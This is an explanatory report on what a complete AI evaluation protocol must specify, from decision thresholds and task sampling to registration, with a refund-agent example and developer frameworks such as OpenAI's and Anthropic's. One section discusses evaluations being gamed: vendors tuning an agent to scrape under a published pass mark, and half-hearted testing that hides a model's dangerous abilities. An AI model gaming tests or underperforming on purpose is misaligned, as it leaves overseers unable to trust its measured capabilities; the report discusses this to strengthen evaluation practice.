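# What a complete AI evaluation protocol must specify

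## What is an evaluation protocol, and what must it contain?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, records what it does, marks the results and reports a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and organisations consult them before buying a system. An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for the whole test, from choosing the tasks to interpreting the result. Two teams that test the same model on the same questions can report different scores if their protocols differ.

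For example, in 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. It developed the test with a centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ran about 30 leading models on it. The best model reached roughly 67% accuracy, according to the company's account in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

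A reader can learn very little from the 67% alone. They can't tell whether it should worry a security official or please a chemist, or what score would lead either of them to act differently. They also can't tell which part of chemistry the 600 questions represent, whether the models could search the web, how long they could reason, or whether each had one attempt at a question or the best of several. They don't know who or what marked the answers, or how a trained chemist or a novice with a search engine would have scored. Nor do they know how much the figure would change with another 600 questions, or whether a 67% next year would come from the same questions. Documentation can provide all of this, but people mostly quote the number without it.

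### The basic terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose a public agency handles 40,000 refund claims a year and wants to know whether to let an AI agent settle claims without a human reviewing each one. The agent is a language model that can look up records and issue payments by itself. The agency has the agent settle each of 400 old claims three times and finds that it is right in 92% of the 1,200 attempts.

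Each of the 400 claims is an item, and each of the 1,200 attempts is a trial. The construct is the ability or tendency that the agency wants to measure, such as "settling refund claims according to the rules". The agency can't observe the construct directly, so it infers it from the marks. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can look up an order, read the result and decide on the next step. The harness is the software that presents the claims, starts and stops the trials and records the outputs. One program may do both jobs, but the distinction is useful because a new scaffold changes the system under test, while a new harness changes the test. The scorer turns an output into a mark. It may be an answer key, a program that checks the amount paid, a human clerk, or a second language model following marking instructions.

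A benchmark is a reusable set of items with a rule for marking them. An evaluation uses one or more benchmarks to test a particular system under particular conditions for some purpose. For example, DualChem is a benchmark, and running a model on it with web search switched off, to help decide whether to release that model, would be an evaluation. A score is the result of an evaluation, so "model M scores 67% on benchmark B" is incomplete even when it is true, because it leaves out the conditions and the purpose.

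Usage varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole activity, and notes in a footnote that others use "benchmark" and "evaluation" instead. It also defines a protocol more narrowly than this report does above. Its definition covers the operational procedures carried out during an evaluation, such as decisions about items, prompts, queries and scoring, but not the interpretation of the result. It therefore leaves out the step at which the agency would decide whether 92% is good enough to permit paying out money.

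### The components

A complete protocol has eight components and a decision link, the stated connection between possible results and the choice they inform.

| Part of the protocol | Question it answers | Error that follows if evaluators leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision link | Which choice will the result inform, and what would each possible result lead to? | Readers set the pass mark after they have seen the score, or apply the score to a choice it cannot support. |
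| Task universe | Which whole population of tasks do the items represent? | A score on convenient tasks passes for a score on the whole job. |
| Elicitation | How much work went into prompts, tools, scaffold and effort settings? | Poor preparation passes for a weak system, or heavy tuning for everyday performance. |
| Administration | Under what conditions did the fixed configuration run? | A time limit, a provider's settings or an open network connection shifts the score, and readers credit the model. |
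| Scoring | What counts as success, and who or what decides? | Marking mistakes and shortcuts enter the score as ability or the lack of it. |
| Baseline | With whose performance should a reader compare the score? | 92% looks high or low according to taste. |
| Uncertainty | How far could the score move on another run or another sample of tasks? | Chance differences pass for real ones. |
| Versioning | Which edition of the items, scorer and software produced the score? | Readers join the results of two different tests into one trend. |
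| Retirement | When does the test stop serving its purpose? | A test with leaked answers, or one on which all the best systems score near the ceiling, goes on informing decisions. |

The decision link comes first because evaluators cannot settle most of the other entries without it. Elicitation, for example, depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. If the agency wants to know how the agent will perform in everyday use, it should test the agent with the prompts and tools that its staff will use. A government that wants to know the worst a model could do in skilled hands needs a long effort to draw out the model's best performance. The International Network applies the same reasoning to comparability. It wants outputs marked by the same criteria in every case, but it lets how strictly evaluators standardise prompts and settings depend on what they are trying to learn.

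### What it means for a score to be valid

A protocol can fill every row of that table and still produce a score that does not mean what readers think it means. The theory of this problem comes from educational and psychological testing, which calls it validity. The prevailing view in that field, set out by the psychologist Samuel Messick in 1995, is that people validate an interpretation and use of scores, not the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, takes the same position. For example, a written driving exam may be good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned this view into a procedure in which evaluators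 write out each inference that leads from the score to the decision, then check them, paying most attention to the doubtful ones.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, applies this to AI by separating two inferences that a reader makes from a score. The first is from the test items to other items of the same kind. The second, which is much larger, is from the items to the construct, and so to other wordings, other formats and real conditions of use. Adding items and narrowing error margins supports only the first inference. The chapter gives the example of a hypothetical coding benchmark that has very stable rankings and passes its internal checks, but whose items were scraped from a popular tutorial site. The top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so their reproducible scores don't establish that they can code.

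The psychometrician Denny Borsboom instead holds that a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world, and gathering evidence is only how people find out. The Stanford chapter adopts Borsboom's criterion as the definition and Messick's accumulation of evidence as the method. This seems sensible, but it doesn't reduce the work, because scores alone cannot reveal their causes. If a model's results on four items correlate, the cause could be two related abilities, or one general ability plus some specific skills, and both theories can predict exactly the same correlations. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from outside the test, either from whether the scores predict something else that matters or from how they change when training changes the ability. On either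 view of validity, the protocol has to name the construct and the intended use before anyone can collect evidence for them.

Evaluators commonly speak of several kinds of validity, three of which recur in AI work.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. If the agency had quizzed its agent on the refund regulations, a high score would have shown that the agent knew the rules, but not that it could settle a claim. That also requires making sense of a muddled letter and noticing that the receipt is for a different product.

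Internal validity is about whether the result comes from the cause the evaluators credit, not from a flaw in the set-up. Suppose some of the 400 old files still contain the clerk's original decision letter. If the agent copies the letter, part of the 92% measures copying.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. The customers who wrote the old claims expected a human clerk to read them. Once customers learn that software pays claims by itself, some will write claims designed to fool it, and a test on archived claims won't include any of these.

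The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as the International Network points out, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Measured against these criteria, the DualChem figure is incomplete. A research lead at Scale told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. The share of questions that a model answers correctly supports a conclusion about novices only if a novice could act on the answers and could not have found them elsewhere. To test this directly, studies compare people who have the AI with people who have, say, only an internet search, and the International Network's guide classes such studies as a separate type of evaluation.

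### Where the list of components comes from

No single standard covers all nine rows of the table. Three recent documents cover most of them, but each leaves out different rows.

NIST published its draft guidance AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. It invited comments until 31 March in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft. The centre changed its name during 2026, and its page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though a news item listed there about its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still uses the old initials.

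The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's numbered practices and describes them as covering protocol design (with principles including comparability, external validity and cost control), debugging, the statistical treatment of uncertainty, data sharing and the wording of qualified claims. The draft therefore covers more of the steps between producing a score and presenting it to readers than the International Network's guide does. It applies only to automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation.

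The Princeton researchers say the draft neglects reliability. According to them, it treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they would make repeated trials a basic requirement. The refund agency can work around its agent's errors only if it can predict where they will occur. If the 8% of settlements that the agent gets wrong are all on claims in foreign currency, the agency can send those claims to a clerk. It can't do that if the errors fall on different claims in every run, although the average is 92% in both cases. The researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and call their findings preliminary. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they found that incorrect charges or refunds were the most common failure across all the models.

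The International Network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, outside testers who mostly work with benchmarks that others have built. It gives detailed guidance on elicitation, including how to split items between tuning and final reporting. It is also detailed on records: model version, provider, settings, full logs, and a numbering scheme that ties each result to one edition of the evaluation. It asks evaluators to state their purpose at the start, consider baselines and report error margins. But it doesn't cover interpreting results, building new tests or testing agents, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. An agency that followed it would have a well-documented score of 92% but no guidance on whether to let the agent pay claims. The guide also warns against saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score too close together to tell apart, but gives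 no rule for withdrawing one.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most procedural of the three documents. The protocol is modelled on a standard procedure for data-mining projects from the late 1990s. It covers any kind of AI and any method of evaluation, including human ratings and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Its six phases are goals and objectives, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions and review. The first phase separates the project's purpose from its technical objectives because, in the authors' experience, many evaluators start with what to measure and never state why.

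PREP-Eval's generality leaves gaps. None of its listed tasks explicitly covers elicitation or retirement, so a team could complete all six phases and still have tested a badly prompted model on a benchmark that should have been retired. PREP-Eval asks for success criteria in phase 1, but evaluators decide on next steps, such as further training or deployment, only after they have the results, in phase 6. A full decision link would move that step to the beginning. The guidance therefore gives the least support to the first and last rows of the table, which cover what a result will lead to and when the test should end.

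### Registering the plan in advance

PREP-Eval's main addition is pre-registration, the last task of its phase 3. Evaluators write down their goals, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and deposit the plan in an open or private time-stamped repository so that others can later compare the report with it. Most jurisdictions require something similar for clinical trials, and many journals and funders in psychology encourage it. The International Network also considers pre-registration best practice. It describes a demanding form in which evaluators review and approve the planned experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start to set up the model for testing.

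A registered plan exposes selective reporting. Suppose a vendor's agent settles 90% of claims correctly. The vendor tests it on 20 separate samples of 100 claims and shows the agency only the best result. By chance alone, that result will average about 95%. It is accurate for that sample but overstates the agent's overall accuracy by about five points. If the registered plan names all 20 samples, the vendor can still report only the best one, but the agency can ask for the other 19. Carro and colleagues see the same gap in the documents that large AI developers publish with their models, which contain very little on why the developers chose the reported benchmarks or whether they ran others.

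A registered plan may need to change. For example, a pilot on 20 claims may show that the harness passes scanned receipts to the agent in a format it cannot open. The agency should then repair the harness before running the full test, even though this departs from the plan. PREP-Eval lets evaluators adjust the protocol after pilots if they record every change and explain each departure from the registered plan in the final report. It also lets them adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. This is riskier, because choosing an analysis in light of the results is one of the practices that registration is meant to catch. A log makes such a change visible, but readers should still trust an analysis chosen at that stage less than one from the original plan.

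Evaluators can also cheat by registering a study they have already run. Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers can make this harder by requiring even small changes to the plan, because evaluators can't make those changes to a finished study.

It is uncertain how much registration would improve AI evaluations in practice. The evidence that it reduces false positives comes from other sciences, where researchers have much the same incentive to report favorable results. PREP-Eval's demonstrations cannot add to that evidence, because five of the six apply the protocol retrospectively to studies that other people had already completed, and the sixth is hypothetical.

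## Which decision is the result meant to inform?

A registered plan can specify the tasks, settings and analysis but leave open how people will use the result. The decision link specifies this in five entries: who decides, which options they have, what threshold separates those options, what happens if the result is inconclusive, and how long the result holds.

Evaluators should write all five down before the first trial, like the rest of the registered plan. Otherwise, someone could easily choose a threshold to suit the score. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, reports how often a model changed its decision about a patient after small changes to the input data. The model failed at thresholds from 2.5% to 5% and passed at 7.5% and 10%. *RISED* describes its default thresholds as starting values that users should recalibrate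 for their own purposes, so a hospital that moved the threshold after the test could claim a good reason.

### The refund agency's threshold

The refund agency can either have a clerk review every settlement before the money goes out or let the agent settle claims alone. Review costs $9 a claim. A wrong settlement costs $300 on average. Suppose for now that the clerk catches every error (real reviewers miss some, which makes review worth less and raises the threshold). If the agent's error rate is e, the expected cost per claim is 300e without review and 9 with it, in dollars. Review therefore pays when

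300e > 9, that is, when e > 9/300 = 3%.

The agent that was right in 92% of its attempts has an error rate of 8%. Leaving it alone would cost $24 a claim, or $960,000 a year over 40,000 claims, while reviewing everything would cost $360,000. The agency should keep its clerks. It might fill in the decision link like this:

| Entry | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of the claims department, advised by the testing team. The vendor has no vote. |
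| Options | Review every settlement, or let the agent settle claims alone. |
| Threshold | An error rate of 3% of claims. |
| Inconclusive result | Keep reviewing, test another 1,000 claims, then act on the best estimate. |
| How long the result holds | Twelve months, or until the model, its instructions or the refund rules change. |

These answers settle much of the test's design. The task universe is the mix of claims that the agency expects over those twelve months. A test made up of unusually hard claims would overstate the cost of dropping review. The metric is the share of claims that the agent settles wrongly on its first attempt, since it gets only one in everyday use. A politeness score may interest the vendor, but the agency can't compare it with the 3% threshold. If the agent's errors fall mostly on large claims, the $300 average will be too low, and the agency should measure dollars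 lost per claim and compare that with $9.

The threshold also determines how precise the test must be. If the agent settled 8 of 100 test claims wrongly, the whole 95% interval (roughly the range of error rates compatible with the result) would be above 3%. The test must be larger when the error rate is closer to 3%. If the agent got 2% of claims wrong, the agency would need about 1,200 different claims before the whole interval fell below 3%. At 2.5%, it would need about 4,500.

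Adding an option can change which results need to be reported. Suppose one claim in five is in a foreign currency, and the agent gets 32% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 8%. If the agency sends only the foreign-currency claims to a clerk, it pays $72,000 to review 8,000 claims and loses $192,000 on errors in the other 32,000. The total of $264,000 is $96,000 less than the cost of reviewing every claim. With only two options listed, the agency would have had no reason to report errors by currency.

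Few organisations start with their costs and options set out this clearly. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to identify them. Evaluators gather documents and interview the people who will choose the system, use it or be affected by it. They then write a "Context Brief" that lists the decisions ahead, such as whether to continue a pilot, and translates people's concerns into things evaluators can observe. The paper's example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. A manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes a question about productivity, and a worry that employees will lose skills becomes one about over-reliance. The example illustrates the method but does not test whether it leads to better decisions. At the refund agency,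 such interviews might reveal that customers appeal refunds that are too small but don't report those that are too large. If the $300 figure came from appeals, it would leave out the cost of overpayments.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) also starts from what the organisation wants. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST took comments on the draft from 7 August to 6 October. According to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, putting objectives first matters because an organisation can otherwise become very good at proving that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. But an objective alone doesn't link a result to a decision. The head of claims can't tell from "settle refunds accurately" what error rate would justify keeping the clerks.

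### Thresholds when nobody can price the harm

The agency can calculate its threshold because it knows how bad an error would be, but a government worried about cyberattacks usually doesn't. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, gives such decision makers a series of steps for getting from the decision to a threshold. It illustrates them with an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system.

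The official fears that the system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The assumptions are that experts will interpret the results and that the official cares only about the coming year and infrastructure in one jurisdiction.

The next step is a threat model, a general account of how someone could use the AI to do harm. In the paper, this model covers only insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure operator. A risk scenario then adds particulars such as the target and the time frame. The limits set at the start reduce the work, since a state without nuclear plants, for example, needs no nuclear scenario.

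Evaluators use the scenario to identify the critical capability, an ability that would make a decisive difference to the attacker. They look for whatever is holding attackers back, the hardest part of the work, or something that would let attackers operate on a much larger scale. In this example, the critical capability is moving from one machine to another inside the network while remaining able to run malicious code. General programming doesn't qualify because the insider can already program, and scouting the network from outside doesn't qualify either.

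The last step is to set the threshold, which the AI reaches if, 10% of the time, it can write code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. Evaluators can run the test against the security products that the operators use.

Gekker and colleagues place three conditions on any such threshold. Evaluators must be able to measure it without too much difficulty. There must be reason to think that a system that reaches it makes the threat more likely. Experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the system has reached it. Gekker and colleagues call this last condition crucial, because a dispute during design does far less damage than one during the final assessment.

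The chain is more useful for identifying what to measure than for setting a threshold. The paper presents the 10% as a working assumption and doesn't derive it, so the chain gives an official no basis for choosing between 10% and, for example, 5% or 20%. That choice depends on how much risk the official will accept. The paper is advice from practitioners, and it describes experiments to validate its guidelines as useful future work.

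To agree, experts also need a written rule for deciding whether a result meets the 10% threshold. Suppose the AI succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. That is 15%, but a system with a true success rate of 8% would do at least as well about one time in five. Without a rule, two experts could accept the threshold and still disagree about whether the system had reached it.

### Decision rules for a close result

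Suppose the vendor improves the refund agent. The agency tests the new version once on each of 400 claims, and the agent gets 10 wrong. The best estimate of its error rate is 2.5%, which is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.5%.

One possible rule is to act on the point estimate. Since 2.5% is less than 3%, the agency drops review. This rule gives the lowest expected loss if the agency has to decide now and can't get more data. Letting the agent work without review has an expected cost of $300 times the expected error rate, or $7.50 a claim, while review costs $9. The width of the interval doesn't affect this calculation because the cost is proportional to the error rate. However, the estimate should reflect everything the agency knows. If the vendor's earlier versions did worse in use than in testing, the agency should expect a rate above 2.5%.

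A stricter rule is to drop review only if the whole interval lies below 3%. Under this rule, the agency keeps the clerks. If the true rate is 2.5%, keeping them costs $1.50 a claim more than it saves, or $60,000 a year. That is worth paying when going ahead wrongly would do harm that nobody can undo or put a figure on, or when the law makes whoever wants the change prove that it is safe. An official deciding whether to release a model that might help attackers shut down a power grid is in this position. If the agency can put a figure on the extra harm, it is better to change the threshold, because the interval rule requires the same 95% confidence however much a mistake would cost. For example, if a wrong settlement really costs $450, the threshold falls to 2%.

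RISED uses three verdicts. A system passes on a measure if the whole 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies on the other side. If the interval straddles the threshold, the verdict is inconclusive and the evaluators need a larger test set. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to seven patient datasets. In one dataset of 99,492 patients, moving the score at which the model flags a patient changed the classification of up to 49.1% of them. The limit was 10%, so the model failed. A dataset of 4,096 patients from a US health survey produced inconclusive verdicts.

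Three verdicts make sense when the decision can wait and more data are affordable, but the extra data aren't always worth buying. The refund agency might need about 4,500 claims in all to get a clear verdict on an agent with a 2.5% error rate. If checking an old claim costs the same $9 as reviewing a new one, the extra 4,100 would cost $36,900. Assuming the agency had no view of the error rate before the test, there is already about a two-in-three chance that dropping review is right. Even knowing the true rate exactly would save only about $26,000 a year on average, compared with dropping review at once. An extra 1,000 claims would cost $9,000 and save about $20,000, so the agency should buy the smaller test and then act on the best estimate.

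That calculation depends on how long the result holds. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the agency gets only a quarter of the yearly saving, about $5,000, and the extra test costs more than it saves. Whoever writes the protocol therefore needs to settle the entries on inconclusive results and duration together.

### How developers and regulators link results to decisions

Developers of the most capable models publish thresholds for dangerous abilities and the steps they will take when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

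OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which can range from approving a release to asking for more tests. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

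OpenAI had to deal with an inconclusive result in August 2026. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and outside organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

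This is close to the rule that the whole interval must clear the threshold, because uncertainty was a reason not to proceed as usual. The response was still milder than what the 2025 framework calls for when a model has definitely reached Critical, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI resolved the doubt after 25 days, announcing on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this second test. In expert-led assessments, the model also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.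 OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a group of testers.

The evidence on Astra was strong, but the threshold's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". If a weaker model had broken into the browser but failed on the operating system, experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether it met the threshold. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds to prevent such disagreement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, similarly criticized the High level for cybersecurity as vague.

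Anthropic has mostly stopped trying to name the deciding tests in advance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The thresholds are descriptions, so a model passes the one for automated AI research, for example, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, whereas an earlier design might have asked for a pass mark. Such an argument can use evidence that no fixed test anticipated, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what finding would stop a release.

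Anthropic's policy is much clearer about who decides and how long a result holds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic must publish a new risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

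The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with simpler ones. CSET describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's Appendix 3, on model evaluations, as requiring evaluators to match elicitation to both the people who might misuse the model and its expected use.

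The appendix also requires independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it can't find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, so a benchmark built to compare models can determine whether outsiders test a new model at all, a much weightier use than its authors may have planned for.

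### Measurement without a decision

One objection is that a lot of useful measurement isn't meant to inform a decision. A researcher who wants to know why models fail at long tasks doesn't need a pass mark, and exploratory work often finds problems that nobody had thought to set one for. *From More to Better*, by Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly supports both sides. It argues that every metric should have a clear role in decision-making, but it also treats learning and launching as separate goals. Netflix, for example, runs some experiments that won't lead to a launch whatever they find. A test of one debugging task can help developers fix a coding agent without determining whether they should release it.

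The objection is right about thresholds, but exploratory studies should still state their purpose in a sentence such as "These results will guide our next experiments and do not support a decision to deploy." Without it, people may later use the numbers for decisions that the study never addressed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars. California collected reports of disengagements during road tests, and the state's motor vehicle department says that they are not meant for comparing companies. Companies test on different routes and under different conditions, so a low count may only reflect easy roads. Federal crash reports also don't adjust for distance driven, so a company whose cars drive further has more chances to report a crash. The refund agency would make the same mistake if it estimated the agent's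 error rate from its complaints log, because few people complain about being overpaid.

Another objection is that thresholds invite gaming. A vendor that knows the pass mark is 3% can adjust its agent until the agent scores just under that on any claims the vendor can see. A developer whose model would need expensive safeguards above a certain level of ability has a reason to test it half-heartedly. These risks are real, but hiding the threshold is a poor remedy because the vendor would still try to get the best score it could, and the agency would lose its protection against someone changing the threshold afterwards. It is better to publish the threshold, keep the test claims secret, draw new ones for the final test and have someone other than the vendor run it.

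For tests of dangerous abilities, Gekker and colleagues recommend including some tasks that are easier than the threshold, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress towards it. The easier tasks also make half-hearted testing easier to spot. If a model does well on every task up to the threshold and then suddenly fails, the evaluators should check how hard anyone tried to make it succeed.

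## Which tasks does the score speak for?

The refund agency's 3% threshold applies to every claim the agent will settle in the coming year, but a test contains only a few hundred. The agency therefore has to know how those few hundred relate to the rest.

Suppose the vendor has improved the agent again. Simple claims, in which the receipt and the rules leave nothing to argue about, make up 70% of the year's total, and the new version gets 1% of them wrong. Another 25% lack a document, such as proof of purchase, and it gets 3% of those wrong. In the remaining 5%, the customer and the seller disagree about what happened, and it gets 10% of these contested claims wrong. Its error rate over the whole year is

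0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.95%.

The agency doesn't know these figures before it tests the agent, and what it finds depends on the claims it puts in the test. Leaving chance aside, three tests of the same agent would give these results:

| Claims in the test | Measured error rate | Verdict at the 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the year's claims | 1.95% | Drop review |
| One third of each kind | 4.7% | Keep the clerks |
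| Simple claims only | 1% | Drop review |

If the agency relied on the test with equal thirds, it would keep its clerks and forgo savings of $126,000 a year. The test with only simple claims happens to lead to the right decision, but it would lead to the same decision however badly the agent handled the other kinds. If the agent got half of the contested claims wrong, its true error rate would be 3.95%, but this test would still show 1%.

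### From the construct to the items

The construct here is "settling refund claims according to the rules". The task universe, which sets the construct's boundaries, is all the claims the agency expects over the next twelve months, with the share of each kind. The agency can't sample those claims because they don't exist yet, so it has to draw from a sampling frame, a list of tasks it can get hold of, such as the archive of claims closed last year. The items are the claims it picks from the archive.

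The frame can differ from the universe in ways that testing will not reveal. For example, contested claims take the longest to close. If half of last year's contested claims are still open, contested claims make up about 2.6% of the archive but 5% of all claims. The agency could test the agent on every file in the archive and would still measure an error rate of 1.7% instead of 1.95%. To correct this, it must know what the archive lacks. The protocol should describe the universe and the frame separately, state where the shares come from, and list the kinds of task that the frame misses.

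### What items leave out and what they add

Items can leave out part of the construct, which testing theorists call construct under-representation. GLUE, a well-known set of English-language tests from 2018, was meant to evaluate general language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) points out that its tasks did not cover how context changes what a speaker means and did not properly cover negation. The refund test would have a similar gap if every file contained all the evidence. Clerks also have to decide what further evidence to ask for, but an agent that never asks could still score well.

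Items can also require an ability that isn't part of the construct. The resulting differences in scores are called construct-irrelevant variance. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

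Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found evidence that this affects BBQ's results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings from the reasoning benchmarks than with those from the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model, so a model that has only improved at reasoning can appear less biased.

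Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared marking format also predicted similar rankings, and did so more strongly than a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). These correlations can't establish what a benchmark measures, because Desai and colleagues didn't separate out general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. But BBQ's questions make the explanation plausible.

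*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing such extra skills separately. Suppose the refund agent has to enter each decision in a complicated form. The agency could give it the correct decisions and see how often it fills in the form wrongly. Those mistakes belong in the score if the agency's payment system uses the same form, because they lead to wrong payments, but not if only the test uses it.

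### Random, stratified and convenience samples

In a simple random sample, every claim in the frame has the same chance of selection, so the agency can estimate the error rate for the whole frame and calculate a margin of error. But the sample provides little information about rare kinds of claim. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 contested claims, and the agent would get about two of them wrong. From so few claims, the agency couldn't tell a 10% error rate from a 20% one.

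A stratified sample fixes this by dividing the frame into kinds (strata) and drawing at random within each. Suppose the agency draws 200 claims of each kind. On average, the agent would get 2 simple claims, 6 incomplete ones and 20 contested ones wrong. That is 28 errors in 600 claims, or 4.7%, the same misleading figure as in the table. But if the agency weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the year's claims, the estimated error rate is 1.95%. Drawing equal numbers of each kind is a good design as long as nobody reports the raw average as the error rate.

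The agency can also send a single stratum to its clerks, as with the foreign-currency claims. Reviewing only the 2,000 contested claims would cost $18,000 a year and prevent $60,000 in errors. For incomplete claims, the error rate is exactly 3%, so review would just pay for itself. If the mix of claims changes, the agency can recalculate the overall error rate without a new test. With 10% contested claims and 65% simple ones, it would rise to 2.4%, provided the agent's error rate on each kind stays the same.

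A convenience sample consists of whatever is easy to get, such as 400 files that the agency already uses to train new clerks. The result holds for those 400 files, but to apply it to the year's claims, the agency needs a separate reason to think the files resemble those claims. Training files probably don't, because someone chose them to teach a lesson. Adding more files from the same folder makes the estimate more stable but doesn't make the sample more representative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a score on it wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

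Evaluators can also choose items deliberately to cover a range of cases. This is often the only option for dangerous abilities, since there is no list of future cyberattacks to draw from. The results can show which of the chosen tasks a model can do, but not how often it would succeed across all attacks, because nobody knows how common each kind will be.

### How researchers choose their items in practice

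Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 from the remaining 522. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made.

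About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, so roughly 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling at all, and 7.0% used nothing else. More than half (55.2%) relied at least partly on targeted selection, in which researchers map out a space of tasks and pick items from it strategically. Another 12.3% used only convenience sampling, meaning datasets that were readily available. The total share that used convenience sampling is either 27% or about 39%, because the paper gives 27.0% once as the total and once as the share that combined it with other methods.

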